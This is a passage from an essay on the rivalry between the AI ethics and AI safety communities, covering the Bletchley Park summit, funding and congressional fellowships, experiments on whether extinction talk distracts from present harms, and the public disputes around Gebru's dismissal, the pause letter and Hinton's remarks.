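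Just before the summit opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They objected that the summit was closed, focused on speculative dangers from systems built by the attending companies, and sidelined the workers and communities already affected by AI. Their examples of present harm included people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by one when applying for a loan.

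These are two complaints, one about the agenda and one about the guest list. The government answered the first by saying that existing national and international processes could best deal with bias, misinformation and job losses, whereas dangers from the most advanced models needed a new forum. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but prime ministers and the heads of AI companies don't travel to take part in the existing processes. The answer also doesn't address the complaint about the guest list, because workers and communities have an interest in how governments handle extreme risks too.

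US Vice President Kamala Harris disputed the summit's vocabulary in a speech that coincided with it. She asked whether explicit deepfake pictures made by an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman he threatens. Wang reads this as asking whose safety the summit was about. Harris also said governments must deal with the "full spectrum" of AI risk, including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity.

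Many people in AI ethics welcomed the speech, but Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, was uneasy. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) observed that Harris had mentioned present harms but still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". His unease points to a choice for the ethics community. Its members can try to widen the term "safety", as Nelson does, and gain access to whatever is organised under that name, or they can insist on other words, such as rights and accountability, and risk being left out.

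### From safety to security

The summit also produced the UK AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The government launched it in November 2023 and promised that it would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. This stated remit was close to the broad definition.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The American government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that year, renaming it the Center for AI Standards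 and Innovation.

The two communities were not competing only with each other, since the British institute moved towards a third agenda, that of police forces and intelligence agencies. The ethics community lost more from this change. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of the safety community's work, and it still tests advanced models and funds alignment research. Bias, however, is no longer in its remit. Some ethics researchers had hoped that a broad reading of "safety" would give them a place in the institute, but ministers were able to change that reading through a press release.

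### Money for each community

Gebru's 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, criticised effective altruism's influence on AI research and linked the movement to a race to develop harmful systems. This criticism concerns what the movement's money does, rather than whether safety takes money away from ethics, and the history of at least one large grant supports it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, hoping to make a future AI developer more careful. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and speed up the race.

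The most detailed tally of grants for AI safety adds up to about $764 million from 2005 to mid-2026. It counts grants that funders reported individually, and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and about $268 million that investors have put into safety start-ups. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants come to $177 million, but its published yearly totals add up to around $305 million, so using yearly totals instead of itemised grants can raise the estimate of a funder's contribution by more than two thirds.

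The tally also shows that effective altruists no longer dominate the funding as they once did. Government bodies account for roughly $340 million, nearly all of it since 2023. Among them, the British institute and its taskforce account for the most, about $159 million, followed by ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, with $74 million.

There is no comparable total for AI ethics, and the available figures cover only a few organisations. Between 2019 and 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations awarded about $6.8 million to three of them: Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's institute DAIR, and AI for the People. In November 2023, on the day the summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and its effects on the public, without saying when they would spend it.

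The $764 million and $6.8 million figures are not comparable. The first covers a whole field over two decades, while the second covers three organisations, two funders and five years. Much of AI ethics also takes place in university departments of law, sociology and computer science, which pay salaries without labelling them as AI ethics spending. Safety researchers work in universities too, but more of their field depends on dedicated organisations whose grants are easy to find. The safety community probably receives more philanthropic money for AI work, but nobody can say how much more.

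The problem of definition also affects estimates of funding and staff. The $764 million includes $9.8 million for the European Union's AI Office, which helps enforce a law that also covers surveillance and discrimination. A 2025 headcount of people in AI safety policy and other non-technical work included the staff of the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which most people would place in AI ethics. Adopting the Safety Conception could move millions of dollars from one community's total to the other's, even if no researcher changed jobs.

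### Fellows in Congress

Money can also buy access to lawmakers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to develop AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

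Lazzaro called this influence covert and attributed it to "Silicon Valley forces". The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government. It was also small compared with ordinary lobbying, as five technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. But fellows work inside an office and can draft its questions and briefings, whereas staff may not read what a lobbyist sends.

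The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which the Washington Examiner later covered in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, a foundation run by the same couple, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and many fellows later got permanent jobs. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

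Horizon replied that it takes no positions on policy, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and lets the host office direct their work. Someone close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI. A funder can still have influence without giving orders, by paying for many people who know its arguments well.

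The placements are well documented, but their effect on legislation is not. The Examiner's main example is a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had hosted a fellow, but his office didn't respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The bill is also weak evidence about the quarrel with AI ethics, because a senator who wants to restrict chip sales to China could also support regulating biased software.

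People from the AI ethics community have also worked in government. Nelson was acting director of the White House science office, a much more senior post than a fellowship, and the blueprint she led made protection from discrimination one of its main principles. But hers was a single appointment by a sympathetic president, and it ended, while a funded programme can place new people in government every year, whichever party is in power.

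### The charge of distraction

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became common in the summer of 2023, after two open letters on AI's dangers. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of existential risk, quotes a Nature editorial that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Buolamwini said that stressing hypothetical dangers shifts money and lawmakers' attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a later House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers. The article itself argues that neither apocalyptic fears nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI does to people in poorer countries.

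Nature's editors also said that talk of AI doom suits technology companies. It can't suit all of them, because Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions were crowding out more immediate challenges. Meta was giving away its models at the time and had reason to fear rules against doing so.

Safety researchers rarely demand in turn that ethics researchers be quiet. Häggström expected the two communities to accuse each other about equally, but found that calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers who complained to him objected to being told to stop talking, and hardly ever to ethicists' work. However, he leans towards the safety side and relied partly on conversations with friends who share his view. The safety community may also have had less reason to complain about how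 attention was shared, because it was gaining attention quickly in 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into steps that can be checked. For each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as more hype and investment, a critic has to show that the effect exists, that extinction talk caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. The second step is often weak. Investment and fear both rose in 2023, but ChatGPT could have caused the rise in investment, and the investment could then have made people worry about faster development.

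Häggström uses a simple model in which AI safety and AI ethics together cover everything to do with the social consequences of AI. If the total attention available for these consequences is fixed, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But a rise in attention to safety might also make people more interested in the social consequences of AI as a whole, and some of that interest could reach ethics.

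Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 30 about safety and 70 about ethics. Then a famous scientist resigns to warn about extinction, and the number of safety articles rises to 80.

| Case | All articles | Safety | Ethics | Share for ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignation | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Fixed pool | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Pool grows a little | 130 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
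| Pool grows a lot | 170 | 80 | 90 | 53% |

Ethics gains articles only if the total grows by more than safety coverage does, which here is 50 articles. In the last case ethics gains 20 articles, but its share falls from 70% to 53%. Tajfel's schoolboys gave up points to stay ahead of the other group, and an ethics researcher who cares about relative standing could feel crowded out in that month too. Both sides could then be right, because one is counting articles and the other is comparing shares.

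### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest test of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. All participants in the first and third experiments lived in the United States, and half of those in the second lived in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

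Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the charge of distraction is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms compared with no headlines.

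| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

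The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, adjusted for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made. Only the first result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it counts against the charge of distraction. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only evidence for distraction, but it narrowly misses the threshold and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third. The two results average to a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Their conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is sound, but their title makes a slightly stronger claim.

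Participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This may somewhat reassure people who fear that the public has lost interest in bias and job losses. However, the experiments lasted minutes, while real coverage continues for months. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, without having to choose between them as a government with time for only one AI bill would.

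Daniel Friedrich found something similar in a much smaller survey, a four-week project for an AI governance course in 2023. He asked 82 students about both kinds of risk and varied which came first. Students who cared more about AI safety also tended to care more about AI bias. The correlation was 0.28, so one attitude accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Students who answered the safety questions first showed no less concern about bias and supported policies against it somewhat more strongly (a standardised effect of 0.23).

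That last result may be due to chance, because Friedrich compared three attitudes in two directions and only this comparison was significant. If the six comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. His survey is better evidence against a large distraction effect than for a helpful effect.

Warning about extinction may not be a good way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to keep people mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenario. Drawing on message tests with 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Safety campaigners who take this advice will be talking about subjects the ethics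 community has worked on for years. Ethics researchers might welcome them as allies, or see them as another group taking over their material.

### Grunewald's indicators

Experiments can't show what happened to real organisations in 2023. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. Grunewald compared policy, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants before and after that spring's wave of media coverage of AI extinction risk.

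Most of the indicators went up. Leading ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before, and searches for several of them and for their organisations rose. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Grunewald counted the Bletchley agenda as evidence to the contrary, though he thought it was weaker evidence because international summits tend to concentrate on global dangers.

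Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction coverage from that of general interest in AI. For most topics, the model showed no clear effect. More searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with fewer for copyright. They were also associated with fewer searches for "AI ethics" itself, a decrease of about 0.1 standard deviations with a margin of error that just excludes zero. This result is small but deserves more notice than Grunewald gave it.

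None of this establishes cause, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, in the same weeks as the surge in talk of extinction. Interest in the new model would have led people to search for ethics researchers anyway. Grunewald's model works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which he admits is unlikely. The figures show that interest in AI ethics didn't collapse that year, but it might have grown faster without the extinction coverage.

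### Grants, posts and policy access

Researchers have measured public concern better than the other resources the two communities compete for, and it is probably the least likely to run out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction among individuals, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

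The few grants on record suggest that ethics organisations didn't lose funding immediately. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two, or about $440,000 and $550,000 a year. Its multi-year grants to them in 2021 were worth about $110,000 and $330,000 a year. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so the 2023 grants may reflect Ford's views before the extinction coverage began.

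Philanthropic money for the two communities also comes from largely separate sources. Ford and MacArthur fund social justice, and Open Philanthropy funded AI safety because of its links to effective altruism. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI, it would probably have spent more on pandemics or malaria rather than fund an AI ethics group such as DAIR. The two communities can compete more easily for public money, because a government that sets aside £100 million for the dangers of AI has to choose which dangers to spend it on.

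Competition for posts is harder to judge. When an outside funder pays a fellow's salary, a senator's office that had no AI specialist gains one, and no ethics researcher loses a job. But the senator may then see no need for a second adviser, and the fellow will decide which experts to call.

In the 2026 book chapter version of his essay, Häggström concludes that the perceived conflict over a fixed pool of attention and money rests mostly on misunderstandings. His conclusion fits the evidence on public concern and, as far as anyone can tell, the evidence on foundation grants. It fits the Bletchley Park summit less well, because bias, democracy and civil rights had to share one of the four round tables there.

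## How public hostility grew on social media after 2020

The exchanges that embittered the AI ethics and AI safety communities were more personal than their competition for seats and budgets. They took place mostly on Twitter (now X), in open letters and in the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that research papers stayed much calmer.

### Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 did the most to shape ethics researchers' distrust, though it had almost nothing to do with AI safety. She was technical co-lead of the company's Ethical AI team. She and six co-authors, four of them also at Google, had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, gives both sides' accounts of the dispute that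 followed. Gebru says Google told her to retract the paper or take its employees' names off it. She answered that she would resign after a transition period unless the company discussed how it had reviewed the paper and guaranteed that this wouldn't happen again. Google rejected her conditions and said it was accepting her resignation immediately.

Gebru calls this a firing. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, wrote to staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored work showing partial solutions to some of the problems it raised. Gebru says she told Google's public relations and policy team about the paper at least two months before the deadline and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Google also objected to an email in which she told a group of women colleagues and their allies that the company's commitment to diversity was empty.

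Dean may have been right that the paper had gaps, but authors can normally add missing references. A company that depends on language models is also a poor judge of whether the public should read about their dangers.

Gebru broke the news on Twitter, and other researchers defended her there. Meredith Whittaker called Google's conduct retaliation. Deb Raji wrote that Gebru had risked everything to protect her team, which was more diverse than any other at the company. Within two days, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed a letter of support, as Kahn reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020). DIGIT later counted over 1,600 signatures from Google employees and 2,512 from others. Two weeks after Gebru left, a group of Google's AI researchers demanded that a vice president, Megan Kacholia, no longer manage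 them. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2020).

The day before she lost her job, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower protection for ethics researchers. She also asked how people could trust any research in the area when there was so much censorship and intimidation. Many of her colleagues took her dismissal as evidence that they couldn't. A company could hire people to find problems in AI and then stop them from publishing what they found, so ethics researchers had a concrete reason to doubt the sincerity of the heads of such companies when they later warned about extinction. People in AI ethics also came to judge others' character by how they had responded to her case. In 2023, they would ask anyone who left Google with a warning about AI what they had said about her dismissal in December 2020.

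### Yudkowsky's post and Aaronson's lecture

On 28 December 2020, less than four weeks after Gebru's dismissal, Eliezer Yudkowsky tweeted a question that began, "Is somebody in 'AI ethics' Terribly Concerned about". Häggström cites it as an example of the occasional "snide remark" from AI safety's leading pioneer. The quotation marks around "AI ethics" hint that the field doesn't deserve its name, and the capitals in "Terribly Concerned" make its concern sound insincere.

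Those opening words don't refer to Gebru, and the date alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky was thinking of her. One sarcastic post is also weak evidence about a whole community. But a reader who had spent that month defending a colleague would have had little patience for a joke about how concerned ethicists are.

By the autumn of 2022, a newcomer could see that the two groups were on bad terms. That November, after five months of working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson told students in Austin about two communities, "AI ethics and AI alignment", that "despise each other" (transcript in Aaronson, 2022, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*).

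Aaronson gave two reasons for the hostility. The first was that ethics people worry mainly that today's systems are biased or serve greedy companies, and alignment people that a future system will kill everyone, so each group feels that the other is "completely missing the point". The second was that ethics people are almost all on the political left, while alignment people are "often centrists or libertarians or whatever". AE Studio's survey only partly supports this second claim, since more than half of the alignment researchers it surveyed called themselves progressive. Aaronson hoped for a single field that would cover every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative.

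He gave his lecture before the release of ChatGPT and several months before the open letters of 2023, so the letters can't have started the hostility, but they brought it to a much larger audience.

### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. Elon Musk was among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign it.

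The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google and was well known by then. The title compares language models to parrots because they string together likely words without understanding them. The letter used the paper to support its opening claim, about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", but *Stochastic Parrots* had argued nearly the opposite about how intelligent such systems are.

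Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, criticised the letter within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and Bender responded on Twitter, where Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

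Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both kinds of risk deserve attention and that citing researchers implies only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This did not answer the four authors' complaint, which was that they did not endorse that sentence.

In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media so that people can recognize it. They pointed out that they had proposed such measures in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's good ideas. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”* stresses that harm comes from people and corporations who deploy automated systems,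 and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

The two sides agreed on some policies but disagreed about the reasons for them. The statement also criticised the letter's origins, calling the institute a longtermist organisation and associating it with a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space. A signatory who only wanted to slow OpenAI down could be described as a supporter of that vision, or as someone fooled by it.

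Journalists quickly treated the dispute as a contest between groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) came out in the same week. One of its two writers traced the most extreme warnings to a "well-monied subculture", effective altruism, and noted that Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. The article also shows that the word "safety" covered very different positions. Yudkowsky had just written in *Time* that stopping dangerous AI might require destroying a data centre in an airstrike, a far more drastic measure than a voluntary six-month pause.

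### Hinton's remark on CNN

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. On CNN on 2 May, he said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He also said the concerns of Gebru and other critics weren't as "existentially serious" as the possibility that machines would become more intelligent than people and take over.

Whittaker answered that week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. She called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks much earlier in their careers. She said she had not seen him at any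 rally or heard him object when Google hired a firm known for fighting unions. She argued that senior people who stay silent when a company punishes critics help make such punishment normal. Mitchell also complained to Fortune about Hinton's silence.

Hinton and Whittaker disagreed partly because they used "existential" differently. In the safety community's sense of the word, Hinton's statement was nearly true by definition, since few people think biased software could wipe out the species. Whittaker meant threats to the existence of particular people. She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that harms falling most heavily on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers are existential in that sense.

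Whittaker was angry about more than a definition. On national television, Hinton had ranked his worry above that of Gebru, who lost her job for raising hers. He had also said that speaking out was easier from outside the company, but Gebru had done it from inside. Whittaker guessed in reply that superintelligence frightened Hinton because it might mean that men like him were no longer the most powerful beings in the world. Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. He later said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but still ranked them below his own worry.

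### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for a worldwide effort to keep AI from causing human extinction and ranked that danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Company leaders had mostly stayed away from the pause letter, which criticised their race, but this time they signed. Because safety researchers were now listed beside the people building the technology, a sceptic could ask whether the warning was a form of advertising. Häggström cites a Twitter post from the next day by Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar, as one example of a "conspiracy theory" that people raise safety concerns in order to distract from real problems.

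A weaker version of the suspicion is easier to defend. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first version of Bristow and colleagues' paper, argues that talk of extinction helps technology companies whatever the speaker intends, because it makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and can steer regulation in their favour. An academic who sincerely fears extinction may therefore help a company without wanting to. On Twitter, though, "you are helping them" is easily confused with "you are working for them", which is an accusation of dishonesty.

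*The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) describes reactions from the following week that no longer fit two camps. Whittaker told an audience in Berlin that there was no evidence AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". A day later Marc Andreessen published an essay claiming that AI would save the world. He too dismissed the fear of extinction as unscientific, and warned that regulation could create a cartel of approved companies. But he also mocked worries about bias and hate speech, and wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Whittaker and Andreessen agreed about extinction and almost nothing else, yet a safety researcher scrolling through replies would have seen both as people who dismissed the danger.

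### What platforms reward

The people involved had reasons to be angry apart from social media. Gebru, for example, had lost her job at Google, and Whittaker had left the company on bad terms. But a platform can still affect which remarks spread, who sees them, and what readers conclude about the other community. Most of the research on these effects concerns American party politics, and none of it covers AI researchers, so it can suggest but not prove how their quarrel grew.

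In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing political side were shared about twice as often as posts about the poster's own side. Each additional word referring to the opposing side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Such words predicted sharing far better than negative or moral-emotional language did. The study is observational. Politicians and news outlets also have professional reasons to attack opponents, so the effect may be smaller for scientists.

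People also learn from the reactions their posts get. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users whose outrage got more likes and shares than usual tended to express more of it afterwards. Doubling the feedback was associated with only about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day, but the effect could add up for a prominent researcher who posts every day for years. Brady and colleagues found the same tendency in two experiments, which makes it more likely that the feedback caused the change. They also found that users adapt to their surroundings, and that in networks where outrage is already common, people's expression of it depends less on how many likes it gets.

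Twitter's ranking system probably made the hostility worse. In February 2023, a few weeks before the pause letter, Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 46% expressed hostility towards an out-group, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected, and said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

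*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) studied 36,000 Reddit communities on all sorts of subjects and found that fewer than 1% of them started 74% of the conflicts. Very active members usually began the conflicts, and less active members carried them on. AI ethics and AI safety have so few prominent voices that a dozen combative accounts could set the tone for both.

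To see how these effects might combine, suppose an ethics researcher writes two posts about the pause letter. In one she explains, as Mitchell did, that nobody has defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and in the other she writes that rich longtermists are trying to frighten everyone again. More people share the second post because it names an out-group, and she notices. Safety researchers who don't follow her see only the second post, which somebody has reposted in anger, and they conclude that ethicists insult people instead of making arguments. Her followers then see a safety researcher's sarcastic reply through another angry repost.

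Readers may also overestimate how angry the writers are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. People who read the posts tended to judge the writers as angrier than the writers judged themselves. Readers who overestimated individual outrage then overestimated the hostility of whole groups.

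### Experiments on feed ranking

Studies of sharing can't show that hostile posts change how readers feel about the other side. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this more directly in a 2024 experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They recruited 1,256 users during the American presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down in each participant's feed.

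Participants who saw fewer such posts grew warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more grew colder. Each change was about two points on a 100-point scale, which Piccardi and colleagues compare to about three years of change in the American population. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts once the feed returns to normal.

In an earlier experiment, however, Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election and found no significant change in how polarised they were. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment on X, which singled out hostile posts. A chronological feed changes everything a user sees, and on Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political content. Together, the results suggest that the amount of hostility in a feed matters more than whether an algorithm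 ranked the posts.

If the result carries over to AI researchers, a person who spent the spring of 2023 reading attacks on their own community would have had a somewhat lower opinion of the attackers by the end. The effect could be larger than in politics, because most Americans already had firm views of both parties, while many AI researchers had barely heard of the other community. It could also be smaller, since researchers meet at conferences and can read each other's papers.

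No published study appears to have collected posts by members of both communities and measured how hostile the posts were. Such a study became harder to do after Twitter announced in February 2023, just before the most heated months of the quarrel, that it would end the free data access academic research had depended on.

### Which side was more hostile

Many people in AI safety believe that the hostility came mostly from the ethics side. Häggström agreed. When he looked for safety researchers telling ethicists to step aside, he found little beyond Yudkowsky's sarcasm and Hinton's ranking. Some effective altruists had the same impression of Twitter in the weeks after the extinction statement, although one admitted that they might simply have been looking out for attacks.

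The insults that Bristow and colleagues collected in the two versions of their paper also fit this view.

| What people in AI ethics have called safety concerns | What people in AI safety have called ethics concerns |
|---|---|
| Fearmongering and alarmism | Dumb |
| A fetish or fixation | Merely arguments about status |
| "Criti-hype" (criticism that repeats the sellers' boasts) | Politically one-sided "pet issues" |
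| Pseudo-religious | Less existentially serious |
| Untethered from reality | |
| Containing nothing of value | |
| "Wishful worries" (problems it would be nice to have) | |

The left column is longer and generally ruder, but Bristow and colleagues chose these phrases to illustrate each side's complaints and did not count how often anyone used them. Some come from newspapers and essays, and "less existentially serious" is Hinton's remark, which he might not consider an insult.

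The opposing case is that people can experience hostility without being insulted. Bristow and colleagues had heard of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of AI escaping control. The questioners may have thought this was normal, because blunt questions are a sign of respect on forums such as LessWrong. The ethicists felt interrogated, uncomfortable and distrustful. Neither the questioners nor an observer counting insults would have recorded any hostility.

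Condescension is also hard to count. Hinton used no rude words in his remark on CNN, but he told a large audience that Gebru's subject mattered less than his. Whittaker said in the same interview that the first people to raise concrete concerns about AI were generally women, particularly women of colour, and that the public paid attention once it was "hearing it from the father". A harsh post by an ethics researcher might reach a few thousand people, most of whom already agree with her. It would be strange to treat that post as equal to Hinton's remark because each is a single remark, or as worse because its language was stronger.

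Some people who warned about algorithmic harm lost their jobs, a harsher penalty than being called a doomsayer. Safety researchers also describe penalties, and say they feared that colleagues would treat them as crazy and that this would hurt their job prospects.

Google's managers pushed Gebru out, and no evidence connects their decision to the AI safety community. Holding safety researchers responsible for it makes sense only if one sees them and the companies as a single group. That view has some basis, since safety researchers work at leading AI labs and effective altruists helped to fund OpenAI. But it is unfair to safety researchers who have never worked at these labs, such as a doctoral student studying alignment at a university.

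Power also affects how people fight. Someone who can call a minister or publish research from inside a laboratory has less need to argue on Twitter. Many ethics researchers believed they had less influence over the companies and the Bletchley summit. If they were right, public criticism was one of the few tools they had left, which would explain why they used it more. That doesn't make every insult fair, or explain why they aimed so much of their criticism at safety researchers who wanted the same companies to slow down.

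Almost everyone who has judged this dispute belongs to one side of it. Häggström leans towards safety, Aaronson was working at OpenAI, and Whittaker had a history with Google. People remember attacks on their own group more easily than attacks by it, so even a sincere account from either side of who started the quarrel is weak evidence.

Johnson (2026), who spent a year as an intern in Google's AI ethics department, doesn't blame either community in *Measuring the Machine*. She writes that disputes on Twitter and at conferences could quickly turn into personal and very public confrontations, and that by 2023 the split was impossible to ignore. She thinks most researchers on both sides have good intentions. In her view, safety researchers tend to judge a system by what it can do, as a benchmark does, while ethics researchers tend to judge it by the social setting in which people build and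 use it. When a safety researcher says that a model "understands" a question, an ethics researcher hears a false claim about the model's nature. This difference could explain honest misunderstandings on both sides, but it explains sarcasm less well.

The available evidence on public insults supports Häggström's view that, at least in 2023, prominent ethics researchers attacked safety more often and more harshly than prominent safety researchers attacked ethics. This evidence is a collection of examples, and a random sample of posts, rated by people who couldn't see who wrote them, might give a different result. The sample would also have to include less famous accounts, because ethics researchers received abuse from anonymous users whom nobody can confidently assign to a community.

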